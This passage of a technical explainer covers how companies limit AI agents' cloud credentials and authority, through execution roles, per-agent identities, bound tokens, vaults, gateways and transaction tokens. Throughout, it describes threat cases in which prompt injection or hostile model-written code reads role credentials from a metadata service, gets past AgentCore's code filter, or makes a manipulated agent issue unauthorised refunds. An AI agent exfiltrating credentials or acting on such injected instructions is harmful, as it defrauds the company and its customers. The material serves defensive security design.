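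When the code does need a role, the company can limit what the role allows, but this takes work. The sample policy in AWS's *Security and access controls*, for example, lets the managed harness call every foundation model in every region, and AWS tells customers to narrow it for production. The company has to work out which permissions the agent uses and revise the role when the agent's job changes. If the role is too narrow, the agent can fail halfway through a task, and people are then tempted to widen the role again.

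Even a carefully written role usually covers more than one task. If the photograph folder holds 20,000 pictures, a role limited to that folder still exposes all of them, although Alice's request concerns only order 1042. Creating a new role for every request would solve this but be a nuisance to manage. In October 2026 AWS introduced session context keys, which let one policy restrict each session to its own data. They work on the second version of the runtime platform. The company has to arrange its data to suit the policy. It also has to track which session belongs to which user, because AgentCore doesn't check that.

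### A separate identity for each agent

Google has moved towards giving every agent its own identity. In March 2026, Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* listed this option as a preview, alongside the default account and custom service accounts. By late November, Google Cloud supported it on its agent runtime, Gemini Enterprise, Cloud Run and Google Kubernetes Engine. Each agent gets a SPIFFE ID and a certificate valid for 24 hours. By default, agents don't share an identity. Google binds access tokens to the certificate.

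With separate identities, a compromised refund agent can't use permissions that the company granted only to its reporting agent. The audit log can also distinguish the two agents, and when an agent acts for a user, the log records both the agent and the user. But a hostile program running as the refund agent can still do anything the refund agent is allowed to do.

Google derives the identity from the resource that hosts the agent, so deleting and redeploying an agent gives it a new identity, even if its name and code are the same. An administrator then has to grant its roles again. The old grants have no effect, but they stay in the access policies until somebody removes them, which makes it harder to see which agents have access to what.

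Separate identities also depend on keeping the credentials apart, which AgentCore's newer Instances option doesn't do. AWS added this option in August 2026. It runs agents on ordinary virtual machines in the customer's account for sessions of up to 14 days, and several agents can share a machine. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* warns that any code on the machine can read every agent's role credentials. That code doesn't need root access, which Unit 42 needed to collect other workloads' SVIDs from a Kubernetes machine.

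So if the refund agent and the reporting agent share a machine, each effectively has both roles, however carefully the company wrote them. AWS advises against putting agents that need different permissions in the same session. Each session has its own machine, so following this advice means paying for more machines and giving up some of the collaboration that Instances was meant to allow.

### Blocking the metadata service

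A company that runs code on its own machines can block the code's access to the metadata service, either by turning the service off or, for some containers, with IMDSv2's hop limit. Legitimate programs also lose access, so anything in the container that relied on the machine's role needs another source of credentials.

The block also has to be somewhere the code can't change it. Sonrai found that AgentCore rejected some code that mentioned the metadata service, but this filter did not reliably stop programs from reaching it. Firewall rules on the same machine are better, though a program with root access may be able to remove them. Since November, customers have been able to run agents on Instances in a privileged mode, which on Linux means as root. AWS gives each privileged agent its own machine, but says the agent can read every credential on it, change the network configuration and stop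 the programs that collect its logs.

Another November addition may offer a firmer boundary. Agents on Instances can now start their own virtual machines, and AWS suggests using small ones to isolate the code that agents run. The refund agent could run each model-written program in an inner machine with no route to the metadata service, and even root access inside that machine shouldn't create one. The company would have to build and maintain this setup itself, and a mistake in the inner machine's network settings could restore access to the metadata service.

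### Fixed functions outside the sandbox

For agents that use AWS resources in predictable ways, Sonrai instead recommends that developers write a small function for each operation the agent needs and run it on Lambda, Amazon's service for running individual functions. The agent calls these functions through AgentCore's gateway, which can also check the caller and the arguments. Each function has its own role, and the code interpreter runs without one.

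For the refund agent, one function could take an order number and return the photograph. A hostile program might get the agent to call the function, but it couldn't use the function's role to list the folder, read the payroll files or do anything else the developers hadn't written. This suits the refund agent, which needs only a few operations that rarely change, but it would work badly for a data analyst's agent because nobody can write a function in advance for every question an analyst might ask. Developers also have to maintain each function, and the agent can't perform a new operation until they write a function for it.

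The function must also check its arguments. If it returns the photograph for any order number, a manipulated agent can request all 20,000 pictures one at a time. To prevent this, the function must compare the order number the agent supplies with the one the current request concerns, 1042, which has to come from somewhere other than the agent.

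## How can credentials be kept out of the agent's reach or made useless when stolen?

The credentials that researchers collected from agents' metadata services were valuable because they also worked on other computers. A company can bind a token to a private key so that a copy of the token is useless without the key. It can also keep credentials in a credential broker, a service that stores them and either releases them to an agent or applies them on its behalf.

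The refund agent probably needs both. The company runs its own order and payment services, so it can make them check that a token belongs to the caller's key. But if the outside payment processor accepts only an API key, anyone who has the key can use it, so the company has to control who gets it.

### Tokens bound to a certificate

Under OAuth, an authorization server issues an access token that sets out what the caller may do. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how to bind that token to the certificate the caller uses for mutual TLS.

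Suppose the refund agent requests a token over a mutual TLS connection, using its SVID as the client certificate. The authorization server writes a hash of that certificate into the token. The agent then sends the token to the order service over another mutual TLS connection, using the same certificate. The order service hashes the certificate from the connection and refuses the request if the result differs from the hash in the token. A thief who has copied the token can't open a connection with the agent's certificate without its private key, and any other certificate has a different hash.

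The hash covers the whole certificate, not just the name in it, so a token stops working when the agent changes certificates. The refund agent receives a new SVID at about 10:20. Once it starts using that SVID, it has to request a new token, even if the old one was valid for an hour. Campbell and colleagues suggest handling this like an expired token, which is simple enough, but with SPIRE's default settings the agent has to do it every half hour.

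The order service also has to ask for a certificate before it sees the token, because the token arrives only after TLS has set up the connection. Companies will therefore often require mutual TLS for everything at a given address. If a load balancer ends the TLS connection, it has to pass the certificate's details to the order service, and the standard doesn't specify how to do that securely.

### Signing every request

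*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a method that works without client certificates. The agent attaches a proof to every request, which is a small JWT signed with its private key. It sends the first proof when it requests a token, and the authorization server writes a hash of the agent's public key into the token.

The IETF's WIMSE group is developing a similar proof for workload identities. The proof accompanies a Workload Identity Token, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular workload. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (IETF, 2026) defines this token, and SPIFFE has a version called the WIT-SVID. Unlike a JWT-SVID, a Workload Identity Token must come with a proof. *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) specifies what that proof contains.

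Brian Campbell of Ping Identity worked on all of these specifications and on the AIMS draft, and the two kinds of proof look much alike:

| Purpose of the field | DPoP proof | WIMSE proof token |
|---|---|---|
| Limit where the proof works | Request type (`htm`) and address (`htu`) | Address (`aud`) |
| Limit when it works | Creation time (`iat`) and, if the server requires it, a `nonce` | Expiry time (`exp`), seconds or minutes away |
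| Let the receiver detect reuse | Unique identifier (`jti`) | Unique identifier (`jti`) |
| Tie it to other credentials | Hash of the access token (`ath`) | Hashes of the identity token (`wth`), any token for a single transaction (`tth`) and other tokens about the user (`oth`) |

At 10:03 the refund agent asks the payment service to make the refund, and sends its access token with a new DPoP proof. The payment service checks the proof's signature with the public key included in the proof, and confirms that the access token contains a hash of the same key. It hashes the access token and compares the result with the hash in the proof. It also checks that the request type and address in the proof match the request it received, that the proof is recent, and that the nonce is correct if it asked for one. To catch reused proofs, it can keep a list of the proof identifiers it has recently seen.

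The hash of the access token matters when an agent holds several tokens. Suppose the refund agent has one token for Alice and another for her manager, who can approve larger refunds, and uses the same key with both. Without the hash, someone who captured a proof made for Alice's token could send it with the manager's token.

The receiver of a WIMSE proof makes similar checks. It must get the list of its own valid addresses from its configuration, because a caller can write anything in a request. It also must not rely on a bearer token in the same request to identify the calling workload, since the request would then be only as secure as that token. The request can also carry tokens about the user, but the receiver may base decisions on them only if the proof includes their hashes.

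Neither proof covers the body of the request, where the refund agent would normally put the amount. If a proxy between the agent and the payment service changed $50 to $500, both proofs would still be valid. Fett and colleagues rely on TLS to prevent such changes, but TLS doesn't help if the connection terminates at the proxy. Campbell and Schwenkschuster warn that their proof does not protect against a malicious intermediary. WIMSE's other method, HTTP Message Signatures, protects the body better because, according to Kasselman and colleagues, it requires the caller to sign a hash of the content too.

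### Where a copied token fails

Suppose the refund agent's access token ends up in a log, where a thief finds it. The thief tries it from a laptop, but the payment service also requires a signed proof. If the thief signs the proof with their own key, the service rejects it because the token contains the hash of a different key.

If the log also contains one of the agent's proofs, the thief can send both, but the proof works only for the same request type and address, and only for a short time. The payment service will refuse the proof if it has already stored that proof's identifier. Campbell and Schwenkschuster recommend this check but admit that it can be difficult for a service that runs on many servers, because they must all share the list of used identifiers. They also tell developers not to log proofs by default.

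Binding also protects against the services that an agent calls, since each receives a copy of its token. Without binding, a compromised order service could send the refund agent's token to the payment service. It can't use a bound token anywhere else because it never receives the agent's private key. Naming a single audience in the token would also prevent this reuse, but Fett and colleagues say many companies have found such restrictions too cumbersome.

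All of this depends on the receiver checking the binding. A service that supports both bound and bearer tokens must reject a bound token that arrives without a proof. But Fett and colleagues expect a service that does not support DPoP to accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. This lets a company update its services one at a time, but a stolen token may still work at those it has not yet updated.

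### An intruder who can use the key

Binding doesn't stop a hostile program inside the refund agent's container, because the program can get the refund agent's SVID and private key from the node agent and sign valid proofs.

Fett and colleagues describe the same problem in web browsers, where a malicious script inside an application can use the application's key. They conclude that there is "most likely no feasible defense" at this level other than keeping the script out. The payment service has no way to detect the misuse, because the proof was signed with the right key.

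Companies can make the key harder to copy by keeping it in a TPM or secure enclave, an option that Kasselman and colleagues mention but don't require. The intruder can still use the chip to sign, but only from inside the container, so the company can end the attack by deleting the container. An ordinary SVID gives less protection because its private key is in the agent's memory. The intruder could copy the key and use it from any computer that can reach the services until the certificate expired at 10:50.

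An intruder who can't copy a key off its chip could still use it to sign proofs with future dates and take them away for later. To prevent this, a DPoP server can require each proof to include a nonce, an unpredictable value that the server chooses, so nobody can prepare proofs far in advance. Supplying a new nonce can require an extra exchange of messages. The standard makes nonces optional, but they seem worthwhile for a service that pays out money.

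### Google's Agent Identity

Google's Agent Identity gives each agent its own SPIFFE ID and a 24-hour certificate, which Google Cloud replaces automatically. The service uses both certificate binding and DPoP. Developers can't create long-lived keys for these identities, though they can for Google's older service accounts.

When an agent calls a Google Cloud service directly, it uses mutual TLS and an access token bound to its certificate. When it calls something through Google's Agent Gateway, it uses mutual TLS to the gateway and DPoP beyond it. A default access policy enforces both.

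Google describes the bound tokens as "unreplayable", which is fair if a thief has only the token. But an intruder in the agent's runtime may be able to use the key there. If the intruder could also copy the key, it would remain useful until the certificate expired, which could take up to 24 hours, compared with an hour under SPIRE's default settings.

The agent's software has to request a bound token. *_agent_identity_utils.py* (2025), part of Google's Python authentication library, does this by default. In version 2.48.0, the library looks for the certificate it expects for up to 30 seconds. If it doesn't find one, it reports an error instead of falling back to an unbound token.

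The error message for a token binding failure includes the name of the setting that turns binding off and allows unbound tokens. This helps diagnose the fault, but a developer whose agent won't start may well turn binding off instead of fixing the fault. The agent will then probably work normally with bearer tokens, so nobody has much reason to turn binding back on. A company that relies on binding should check this setting whenever it deploys an agent.

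### Logging in to a vault with an SVID

Binding can't protect the payment processor's API key, because the processor doesn't check who is presenting it. The company can keep the key in a vault and let the refund agent log in to the vault with its SVID, so the agent doesn't need a bootstrap secret to get in.

HashiCorp's vault has supported SPIFFE logins directly since version 1.21, according to *AI Identity*. When the refund agent connects, the vault checks the SVID against the trust bundle for example.org and reads the name `spiffe://example.org/refund-agent`. It then releases the payment processor's key if a rule allows this name to read it. An administrator has to install the trust bundle and write the rule, but neither is secret.

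The vault is then only as trustworthy as the SPIRE server that issues the SVIDs. A hostile program inside the agent's container can also log in to the vault, because workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content" (*AI Identity*).

### Amazon's token vault

Amazon's AgentCore Identity includes a vault for agents. It stores API keys, OAuth access tokens, and the refresh tokens that programs can trade for new access tokens when the old ones expire. It also stores client secrets, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves to OAuth servers. Amazon encrypts them all, and customers can supply their own encryption keys.

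An agent needs a workload identity to use the vault. AgentCore creates one automatically for an agent on its runtime, and a company can create one by hand for an agent hosted elsewhere, according to AWS's *Understanding workload identities*.

AWS's *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* uses the example of an agent that schedules meetings in a user's Google calendar:

1. The user signs in to a web application and asks for a meeting. The application sends the agent the request and the user's access token.
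2. The agent passes that token to AgentCore Identity, which checks its signature and expiry time. AgentCore Identity then gives the agent a token of its own, bound to this user's identity.
3. The agent asks for access to the user's calendar. The vault has no Google token yet, so the user signs in to Google and consents. AgentCore Identity collects the new Google token and stores it under both the agent's identity and the user's.
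4. The agent asks again, and the vault returns the Google token.
5. The agent calls Google Calendar with the token.

Because the token is stored under both the agent's and the user's identities, another agent can't fetch it, and this agent can't fetch it while working for another user. As long as the token remains valid, the agent can retrieve it again without asking the user. AWS presents this as a cure for "consent fatigue", and people do tend to approve requests without much thought when they get too many. But the user may not notice a later retrieval.

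After step 4, the Google token is in the agent's memory, where an intruder could copy it. The user's token for the web application has been there since step 1. The vault mainly protects the tokens that the agent hasn't requested. If 300 employees had connected their calendars, an intruder should get only the tokens of those who used the agent during the break-in, which is much better than getting all 300 from a file.

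### Gateways that apply the credential

A broker can use the credential on the agent's behalf instead of handing it over. Suppose the company puts a gateway between the refund agent and the payment processor. The agent sends the gateway a refund request without an API key and authenticates with its SVID. The gateway checks that the refund agent may use the processor, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the reply.

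An intruder in the agent can still send requests through the gateway, but can't steal the key. This makes recovery easier. If the agent has ever held the key, the company has to replace the key after a break-in because the intruder may have copied it. With a gateway, the company can delete the container and keep using the same key, provided the gateway never includes the key in a reply or error message.

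Google's auth manager is a vault and broker that agents log in to with their SPIFFE IDs. An administrator sets up each outside service with OAuth, an API key or a plaintext password (which Google Cloud advises against). Normally the agent retrieves the credential from the auth manager. But when a company uses Agent Identity with both Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, the auth manager encrypts users' credentials and the gateway decrypts them, so the agent never has access to the originals.

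Google promises this only for end users' credentials, such as those that Gemini Enterprise's connectors obtain. The payment processor's key belongs to the company, not to Alice, so the company shouldn't assume that the promise covers it.

Gateways take more work than vaults. A gateway has to support the different forms of credentials that outside services accept. It also has to read the agent's requests in order to add credentials to them, which gives it access to customers' data as well as keys. And it must authenticate every caller, preferably with proof of possession. A gateway that added the payment key to any request from the company's network would repeat the mistake of the early metadata services, which trusted a request because of where it came from.

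### Keeping credentials away from the model

A vault or gateway gives little protection if a credential ends up in the text the model reads. The model could repeat it in an answer or a tool call, and an attacker could write a message asking it to. In the AIMS draft, Kasselman and colleagues therefore state that the model "MUST NOT have access to an agent's credentials" or to those needed for tools and services.

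Yaron Sheffer asked for such a rule on 3 June 2026, in his review of an earlier version. He argued that the model is the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection, and that the architecture should require the separation instead of leaving it to developers. The version published in July contains the rule but doesn't specify how to enforce it.

Under this rule, the refund agent's model may generate a request for a $50 refund on order 1042, but ordinary code has to add the credential and send the request. The company also has to keep keys out of the system prompt, tool descriptions and tool results.

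Under the rule, the model never holds the key, but whenever it requests a refund, the agent's code uses the key on its behalf. Kasselman and colleagues say that the rule prevents the model from using credentials as well as exposing them, which is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

The rule also applies only to the model, not the rest of the agent. In AWS's calendar example, the agent's code can hold the Google token and still comply, as long as it never passes the token to the model. But if the model can write code that runs in the same container, that code may be able to read the token and print it. The company would then need something stronger than careful programming to keep the token from the model.

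Bu (2026), replying to Sheffer on the working group's mailing list, proposed that a company treat the part of the agent that deals with the model as untrusted. A separate component would hold the credentials and signing keys, obtain tokens, and enforce the company's policy. It would accept only constrained requests from the model's side and could reject them. Even if prompt injection took over the planner, which decides what the agent does next, this component would still enforce the policy.

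The company could build this with two containers. One would run the planner, which talks to the model. The other would run a small program that accepts an order number and an amount, and it would have its own service account, registration entry and SPIFFE ID. Code in the planner's container wouldn't match that entry, so the node agent wouldn't issue it the SVID for making refunds. The planner would still need its own identity so the second program could authenticate it, but that identity would only allow it to submit requests.

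Bu suggested this briefly, without an implementation or test results. It fits the refund agent well because a refund request has only two fields. An agent with hundreds of tools would need a limited request format for each one, and developers might add a general-purpose format that accepts almost any request. The separation also can't stop a manipulated planner from submitting a harmful request that the policy allows.

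### The broker as a target

A broker gathers credentials that used to be spread across many places. Suppose the company's agents use 60 outside accounts. If each agent keeps its own credentials in a file, a thief who breaks into one agent may get access to two or three accounts. A thief who takes over the broker could get the credentials for all 60, likely including the longest-lasting API keys and refresh tokens.

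Encryption helps if a thief steals only the stored data. Amazon encrypts its vault with keys from a separate key management service, so a copy of the database is useless without access to that service. But a working broker must be able to decrypt credentials, and an intruder who controls it may be able to make it do so. An administrator's account is just as dangerous, because someone who can change the access rules can let another program fetch a key through a normal request.

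Still, leaving the keys in files spreads the risk less than it seems to, because untracked copies build up. With a broker, one team can protect the keys and see which agent requested each one. Google Cloud, for example, records access to users' credentials under the agent's SPIFFE ID and lets customers limit which networks can reach the auth manager. For most companies with more than a few keys to outside services, a broker is probably safer.

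Every agent also depends on the gateway. If a vault fails, an agent that has already fetched its key can keep working, but if the gateway fails, every call that needs a credential it holds stops. The company therefore has to weigh the gateway's better protection against the cost of running enough copies to survive a failure.

The company can limit the damage by running separate brokers with different administrators, for instance one for payments and another for everything else. It can also store fewer keys. Its own order service can accept the refund agent's SVID directly, so the broker doesn't need a key for that service. If the outside payment processor offers restricted keys, the company could store one that can only issue refunds. A thief who emptied the broker could still send fraudulent refunds with that key, but couldn't use it to change the company's bank details.

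## How does an agent get authority for one task and no more?

A payment key that can only issue refunds still works for any order and any amount. The refund agent's SVID doesn't limit the order or the amount, because it contains only a name. Alice asked for a refund of at most $50 on order 1042, and the payment service can enforce those limits only if it receives them in a form the agent can't alter.

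OAuth tokens can carry such limits. Before the company issues any, it has to decide what the names in them refer to.

### Code, copies and tasks

The refund agent's code is an image that may run both in production and in a test cluster. A deployed agent is that code with a particular configuration and set of permissions. Kubernetes may run five copies of the deployed agent at once, and each copy may handle many tasks for different users. A rule such as "may issue refunds" normally applies to the deployed agent, but somebody investigating a bad refund also wants to know which task and user it was for, and perhaps which copy issued it.

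Kasselman and colleagues require one identifier per agent but don't specify whether five copies of an agent count as one agent or five. A company using SPIRE decides this when it writes its registration entries. The AIMS draft deals with tasks in the audit log, where each record must include a transaction or request number, the agent, and any user it is acting for.

Google Cloud derives the agent's name from the resource that hosts it, so the name identifies a deployed agent. Google Cloud doesn't explain how it treats copies or sub-agents (agents that another agent starts or calls). Copies running under one resource presumably share a name, and a sub-agent presumably gets its own name only if the developer deploys it separately.

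In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity system for agents, a company first creates a blueprint (a template for one kind of agent) and then creates agent identities from it. The blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for the identities, which have no credentials of their own. Microsoft gives the example of a sales assistant deployed separately for North America, South America and several types of customer. An administrator can disable one of these agents or all of them at once.

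Microsoft recommends one identity for each logical agent, meaning an agent with its own responsibilities, and says that copies of that agent should share it. On its best-practice page, Microsoft also tells customers to "provision a unique identity per agent instance". "Instance" here probably means a deployed agent and not a copy, because Microsoft warns on the same page against sharing identities between different agents.

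Sub-agents with different jobs get separate identities. In one of Microsoft's examples, three retail agents run in the same Kubernetes namespace under one blueprint, and each has permissions for its own data. Agents run by different teams or on different platforms need separate blueprints, because anyone who steals a blueprint's credentials can get tokens for every identity created from it.

| System | What receives an identity | Copies | Sub-agents |
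|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Each agent | No rule | One identifier each, like any agent |
| Google Agent Identity | The resource hosting the agent | Not specified | Not specified |
| Entra Agent ID | Each logical agent | Share one identity | Separate identities if their jobs differ |

Entra also lets a coordinating agent create a temporary identity for one task and delete it afterwards. This limits how long an attacker can use a compromised identity, but creating one takes an unpredictable amount of time. Microsoft says an identity for every meeting or document isn't practical at high volume, and recommends shared identities with session numbers instead.

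That seems right for refunds too. If the company handles 300 requests a day, creating 300 identities with the same permissions would mostly add clutter. The company can instead give the refund agent one lasting identity and name Alice and order 1042 in the token.

### An SVID in place of a client secret

In OAuth, the program that requests a token is the client. It usually authenticates to the authorization server with a client secret, which somebody has to deliver to it. *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how the client can authenticate with an SVID instead.

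The refund agent opens a mutual TLS connection to the company's authorization server with its X.509-SVID and gives its SPIFFE ID as the client name. The server checks the certificate against the trust bundle for example.org. It also confirms that the certificate contains exactly one SPIFFE ID, that the ID matches the name in the request, and that the company has registered the agent as a client.

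The agent can send a JWT-SVID instead. Because this is a bearer credential, the authorization server must be its only audience. The draft's example JWT-SVID is valid for five minutes. The agent can also use a WIT-SVID with a signed proof.

An administrator still has to set up trust between the two systems beforehand. This includes configuring the address of the trust bundle, because the authorization server can't work it out from an SVID. A registration can cover a group of names by ending in `/*`. For example, `spiffe://example.org/refund-agent/*` would match a copy named `refund-agent/7` but not a separate program named `refund-agent-test`.

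### The agent's own authority and Alice's

Some of the refund agent's work doesn't involve a user. If the agent checks for failed refunds every night, it can use OAuth's client credentials grant, authenticating with its SVID and receiving a token for its own permissions. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes a slightly different process in Entra, where the blueprint obtains the token for the agent identity and an administrator must have granted all the permissions.

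Microsoft notes that this kind of access is usually broad. If the refund agent also used such a token for Alice's request, the payment service would have no evidence that Alice was involved and couldn't apply her limits.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend the authorization code grant when an agent works on a user's behalf. The agent sends the user's browser to the authorization server, where the user signs in, preferably with a passkey, and approves the access. The server returns a short code through the browser. The agent authenticates with its SVID and exchanges the code for a token. It never sees the user's password.

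Entra's agents can't start this process. According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, a client application signs the user in and passes the user's token to the agent. Users also can't consent interactively to an agent identity's permissions, so an administrator has to approve them on the blueprint in advance. This spares Alice repeated consent prompts, but it means the administrator decides what the agent may do in her name.

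### Exchanging Alice's token

Alice is already signed in to the company's support application, so the refund agent doesn't need to send her through another sign-in page. It can use token exchange, which trades one token for another with a different audience, scope or subject. The standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, covers both impersonation and delegation. Delegation produces a token that names both Alice and the agent, whereas impersonation names only Alice, so the payment service can't distinguish her from the agent.

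*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that agents should use delegation because impersonation makes it hard to establish who was responsible for a mistake.

The exchange for Alice's request could go like this:

1. The support application sends the refund agent Alice's request and an access token. The token's audience is the refund agent.
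2. At 10:02 the agent sends that token to the authorization server, authenticates with its SVID and asks for a token for the payment service.
3. The server checks that Alice's token is valid and intended for this agent. It also checks that company policy lets the agent act for Alice at the payment service.
4. The server issues a new token, which the agent presents to the payment service.

The new token might contain these claims, with clock times here in place of the usual numeric timestamps:

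```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.org",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.org/refund-agent" },
  "client_id": "spiffe://example.org/refund-agent",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.org",
  "scope": "refunds.create",
  "iat": "10:02",
  "exp": "10:17"
}
```

The token's subject, `sub`, is the user whose authority the agent is using, and its actor, `act`, is the agent. The order service isn't the token's audience, so it should reject the token, and the agent needs a second token exchange to read the order. The company can also bind both tokens to the agent's key.

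Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's name in `client_id`. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* uses `client_id` for the registered client and `act` for whoever is exercising the authority. The refund agent is both, but the two would differ if the support application were the registered client and ran several agents.

Deployments don't always follow the same convention. In Red Hat's demonstration, where the user is also called Alice, the exchanged token has the agent as the subject and Alice as the actor. A payment service built for the AIMS arrangement would treat the agent as the user and might look up the wrong refund limit. The issuer and the receiving service have to agree on what each field means, even if both support token exchange.

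Red Hat performs the exchange in a proxy in front of the service that runs the agents. Developers then don't have to write authentication code for each agent, and an administrator can change the exchange rules in one place.

### A token for order 1042

The token from the exchange has the scope `refunds.create`, which covers every refund that Alice and the agent may make. To limit the agent's authority to one task, the company can use a transaction token, a short-lived, signed JWT that describes one transaction and accompanies it from service to service (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026, *Transaction Tokens*).

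In one example, a customer orders 100 Microsoft shares through a broker's public interface. The interface sends the customer's access token and the order details to a transaction token service, which issues a token valid for six minutes. Each internal service passes this token on unchanged. If a service changed 100 shares to 1,000 in the token, the signature would become invalid.

This protects the details only after the token service has signed them. If the payment service requested the token when it received the refund agent's call, the token would contain whatever order number the agent had supplied. A manipulated agent could ask for order 1043 and get a correctly signed token for it.

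The support application should therefore request the token before it calls the agent. Alice enters the order number and the limit in a form, and the application sends them to the token service with her access token. The result might be:

```
{
  "aud": "example.org",
  "txn": "c41e7a90",
  "sub": "alice",
  "req_wl": "spiffe://example.org/support-app",
  "scope": "orders.read refunds.create",
  "tctx": {
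    "order": "1042",
    "max_refund": "50.00",
    "currency": "USD"
  },
  "iat": "10:00",
  "exp": "10:06"
}
```

The `tctx` field holds the details that must stay the same throughout the transaction, `txn` is the transaction's unique number, and `req_wl` is the workload that requested the token. The refund agent sends this token to the payment service and authenticates with its SVID, because a transaction token doesn't identify the caller. The payment service compares the agent's request with `tctx` and refuses any refund for order 1043 or above $50. It must also stop accepting the broader access token for refunds, or a manipulated agent could use that instead.

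The token service must not issue a transaction token with more scope than the token it received. If it can't determine the received token's scope, it must reject the request. It can also restrict which workloads may request transaction tokens, so the company could allow the support application to request them but not the refund agent.

A $50 limit in the token caps each request but not their total. If the agent sends two requests for $50 before 10:06, both comply with the token, and the company loses $100. The payment service can prevent this by accepting each transaction number only once, which would also stop a thief from reusing a copied token. As with signed proofs, this isn't always feasible when several copies of a service have no shared memory. It would also block the second refund when an agent has good reason to refund $30 and then $20, so a service that allows partial refunds needs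 to keep a running total.

Six minutes may also be too short for an agent, because it might have to wait for a model or a slow tool. The token service can issue a replacement with a later expiry time if the old token hasn't expired. A replacement can reduce the permitted actions but not extend them, and it must keep the same transaction number, user and trust domain. The draft recommends limiting the number of replacements if they extend the lifetime.

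### The intersection of permissions

The company has set limits on what Alice may do and what the refund agent may do, and Alice has set limits for this task. An action should go ahead only if all three permit it. If U is the set of actions open to the user, A the agent's set and T the task's, the effective permission is their intersection:

```
P = U ∩ A ∩ T
```

With some invented limits, the refund request works out as follows:

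| | Alice | Refund agent | This task | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Her region | All orders | 1042 | 1042, if it is in her region |
| Make a refund | Up to $200 | Up to $100 | Up to $50 | Up to $50 |
| Change a delivery address | Yes | No | No | No |

If Alice could approve only $30, the effective limit would be $30, even if she had entered a higher amount in the form. She can't use the agent to exceed her own limit, and she can't use her wider permissions to give the agent powers the company has withheld from it.

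Red Hat applies the rule to users and agents. In its example, a user named Alice has access to engineering and finance documents, while an agent called `summarizer-hr` may read only human resources documents. When she delegates to the agent, it can read nothing for her because their permissions don't overlap. An agent's name doesn't grant access, so a newly deployed agent called `summarizer-everything` would have none until an administrator added a rule for it.

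The rule has the same drawback as AWS's advice on execution roles. If Alice has no access to the payment system, U contains no refunds and neither does P. The company could give her a specific permission to request refunds through the agent, without giving her access to the payment system itself. Or the agent could use its own authority, but then the company has to enforce Alice's limits somewhere else.

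Limiting an agent's authority is even harder when it works for a group. In a shared chat channel, a manager who can approve refunds of up to $500 and a trainee who can't approve any may both instruct the same agent. If the agent has only the permissions everyone shares, it can't make refunds, but if it has the manager's permissions, the trainee can use it to make refunds they aren't allowed to approve. South says that no popular protocol supports such shared agents. The company could use a separate token for each person's request, but that only works if the agent can tell which request each action belongs to.

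### Access to another company's services

Before refunding order 1042, the refund agent might need to ask the courier whether the parcel was damaged on the way. The courier has its own authorization server, which doesn't accept example.org's tokens. A transaction token wouldn't help, because it is valid only inside the trust domain that issued it.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend identity chaining, in which the agent exchanges its current token for a signed grant at example.org's authorization server. It then presents the grant to the courier's authorization server, which checks the signature and issues an access token for the courier's service. The courier decides how much access to give. The grant should disclose only what the courier needs for that decision, which probably includes the order's tracking number but not Alice's refund limit.

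When both authorization servers trust the same company sign-in system, a variant lets the agent use evidence of Alice's earlier sign-in, so she doesn't have to sign in again. This suits a business that buys several online services and manages its employees' accounts in one place.

An Entra agent identity can receive tokens only in the tenant (one customer's section of Entra) where it was created. A supplier that wants its agent to work for many customers can publish a blueprint, which creates an agent identity in each customer's tenant.

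Identity chaining requires that the two companies have already agreed to trust each other. Prakash considers this a structural weakness of OAuth, and South also says current OAuth systems may fall short when agents cross between organizations. An administrator can easily arrange this trust with one courier. But a purchasing agent that finds a new shop online has nobody to arrange it, and would have to use whatever sign-up process the shop offers.

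### When one agent calls another

The refund agent may ask a second agent to assess the photograph of the broken goods. It shouldn't forward its own access token, because the second agent could then make refunds. Instead, it can use token exchange to get a token that only permits reading the photograph. The `act` field can hold earlier actors inside later ones:

```
"sub": "alice",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://example.org/damage-agent",
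  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.org/refund-agent" }
}
```

This records that the damage agent is acting for Alice after receiving the work from the refund agent. However, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the token exchange standard allows this nesting but sets no common rules for preserving or checking the chain of actors, so one authorization server might keep every earlier actor while another drops them. The draft defines six versions of the rules, which differ partly in how much of the chain each service can see.

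*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a different record. Each time one agent hands the work to another, the transaction token service issues a replacement token. The new token keeps the same user and original actor, and a separate field changes to describe the current agent. An investigator looking for the agent that caused the damage would therefore have to look in a different place than in the nested version, which will complicate matters for companies that use both.

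South is mainly concerned that each agent in such a chain may pass on more authority than the next one needs. OAuth can issue a narrower token at every step, but somebody has to choose the narrower scope, and an agent that starts others while it works may not have a policy for each of them.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) lets the agent holding a token decide how much authority to pass on. He argues that nobody can change a JWT after it is signed, so an agent that wants to pass on less authority has to get a new token from an issuer. An AIP token for a chain of agents consists of signed blocks, and each agent can add a block without contacting a server.

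For Alice's request, the company's system could sign a first block that permits reading order 1042, refunding up to $50 and passing the work on at most twice. The refund agent would add a block naming the damage agent and permitting it only to read the photograph. A service that receives the token checks every signature and requires the action to satisfy all the blocks. If the damage agent added a third block permitting refunds, a refund request would still fail the check because the second block excludes refunds.

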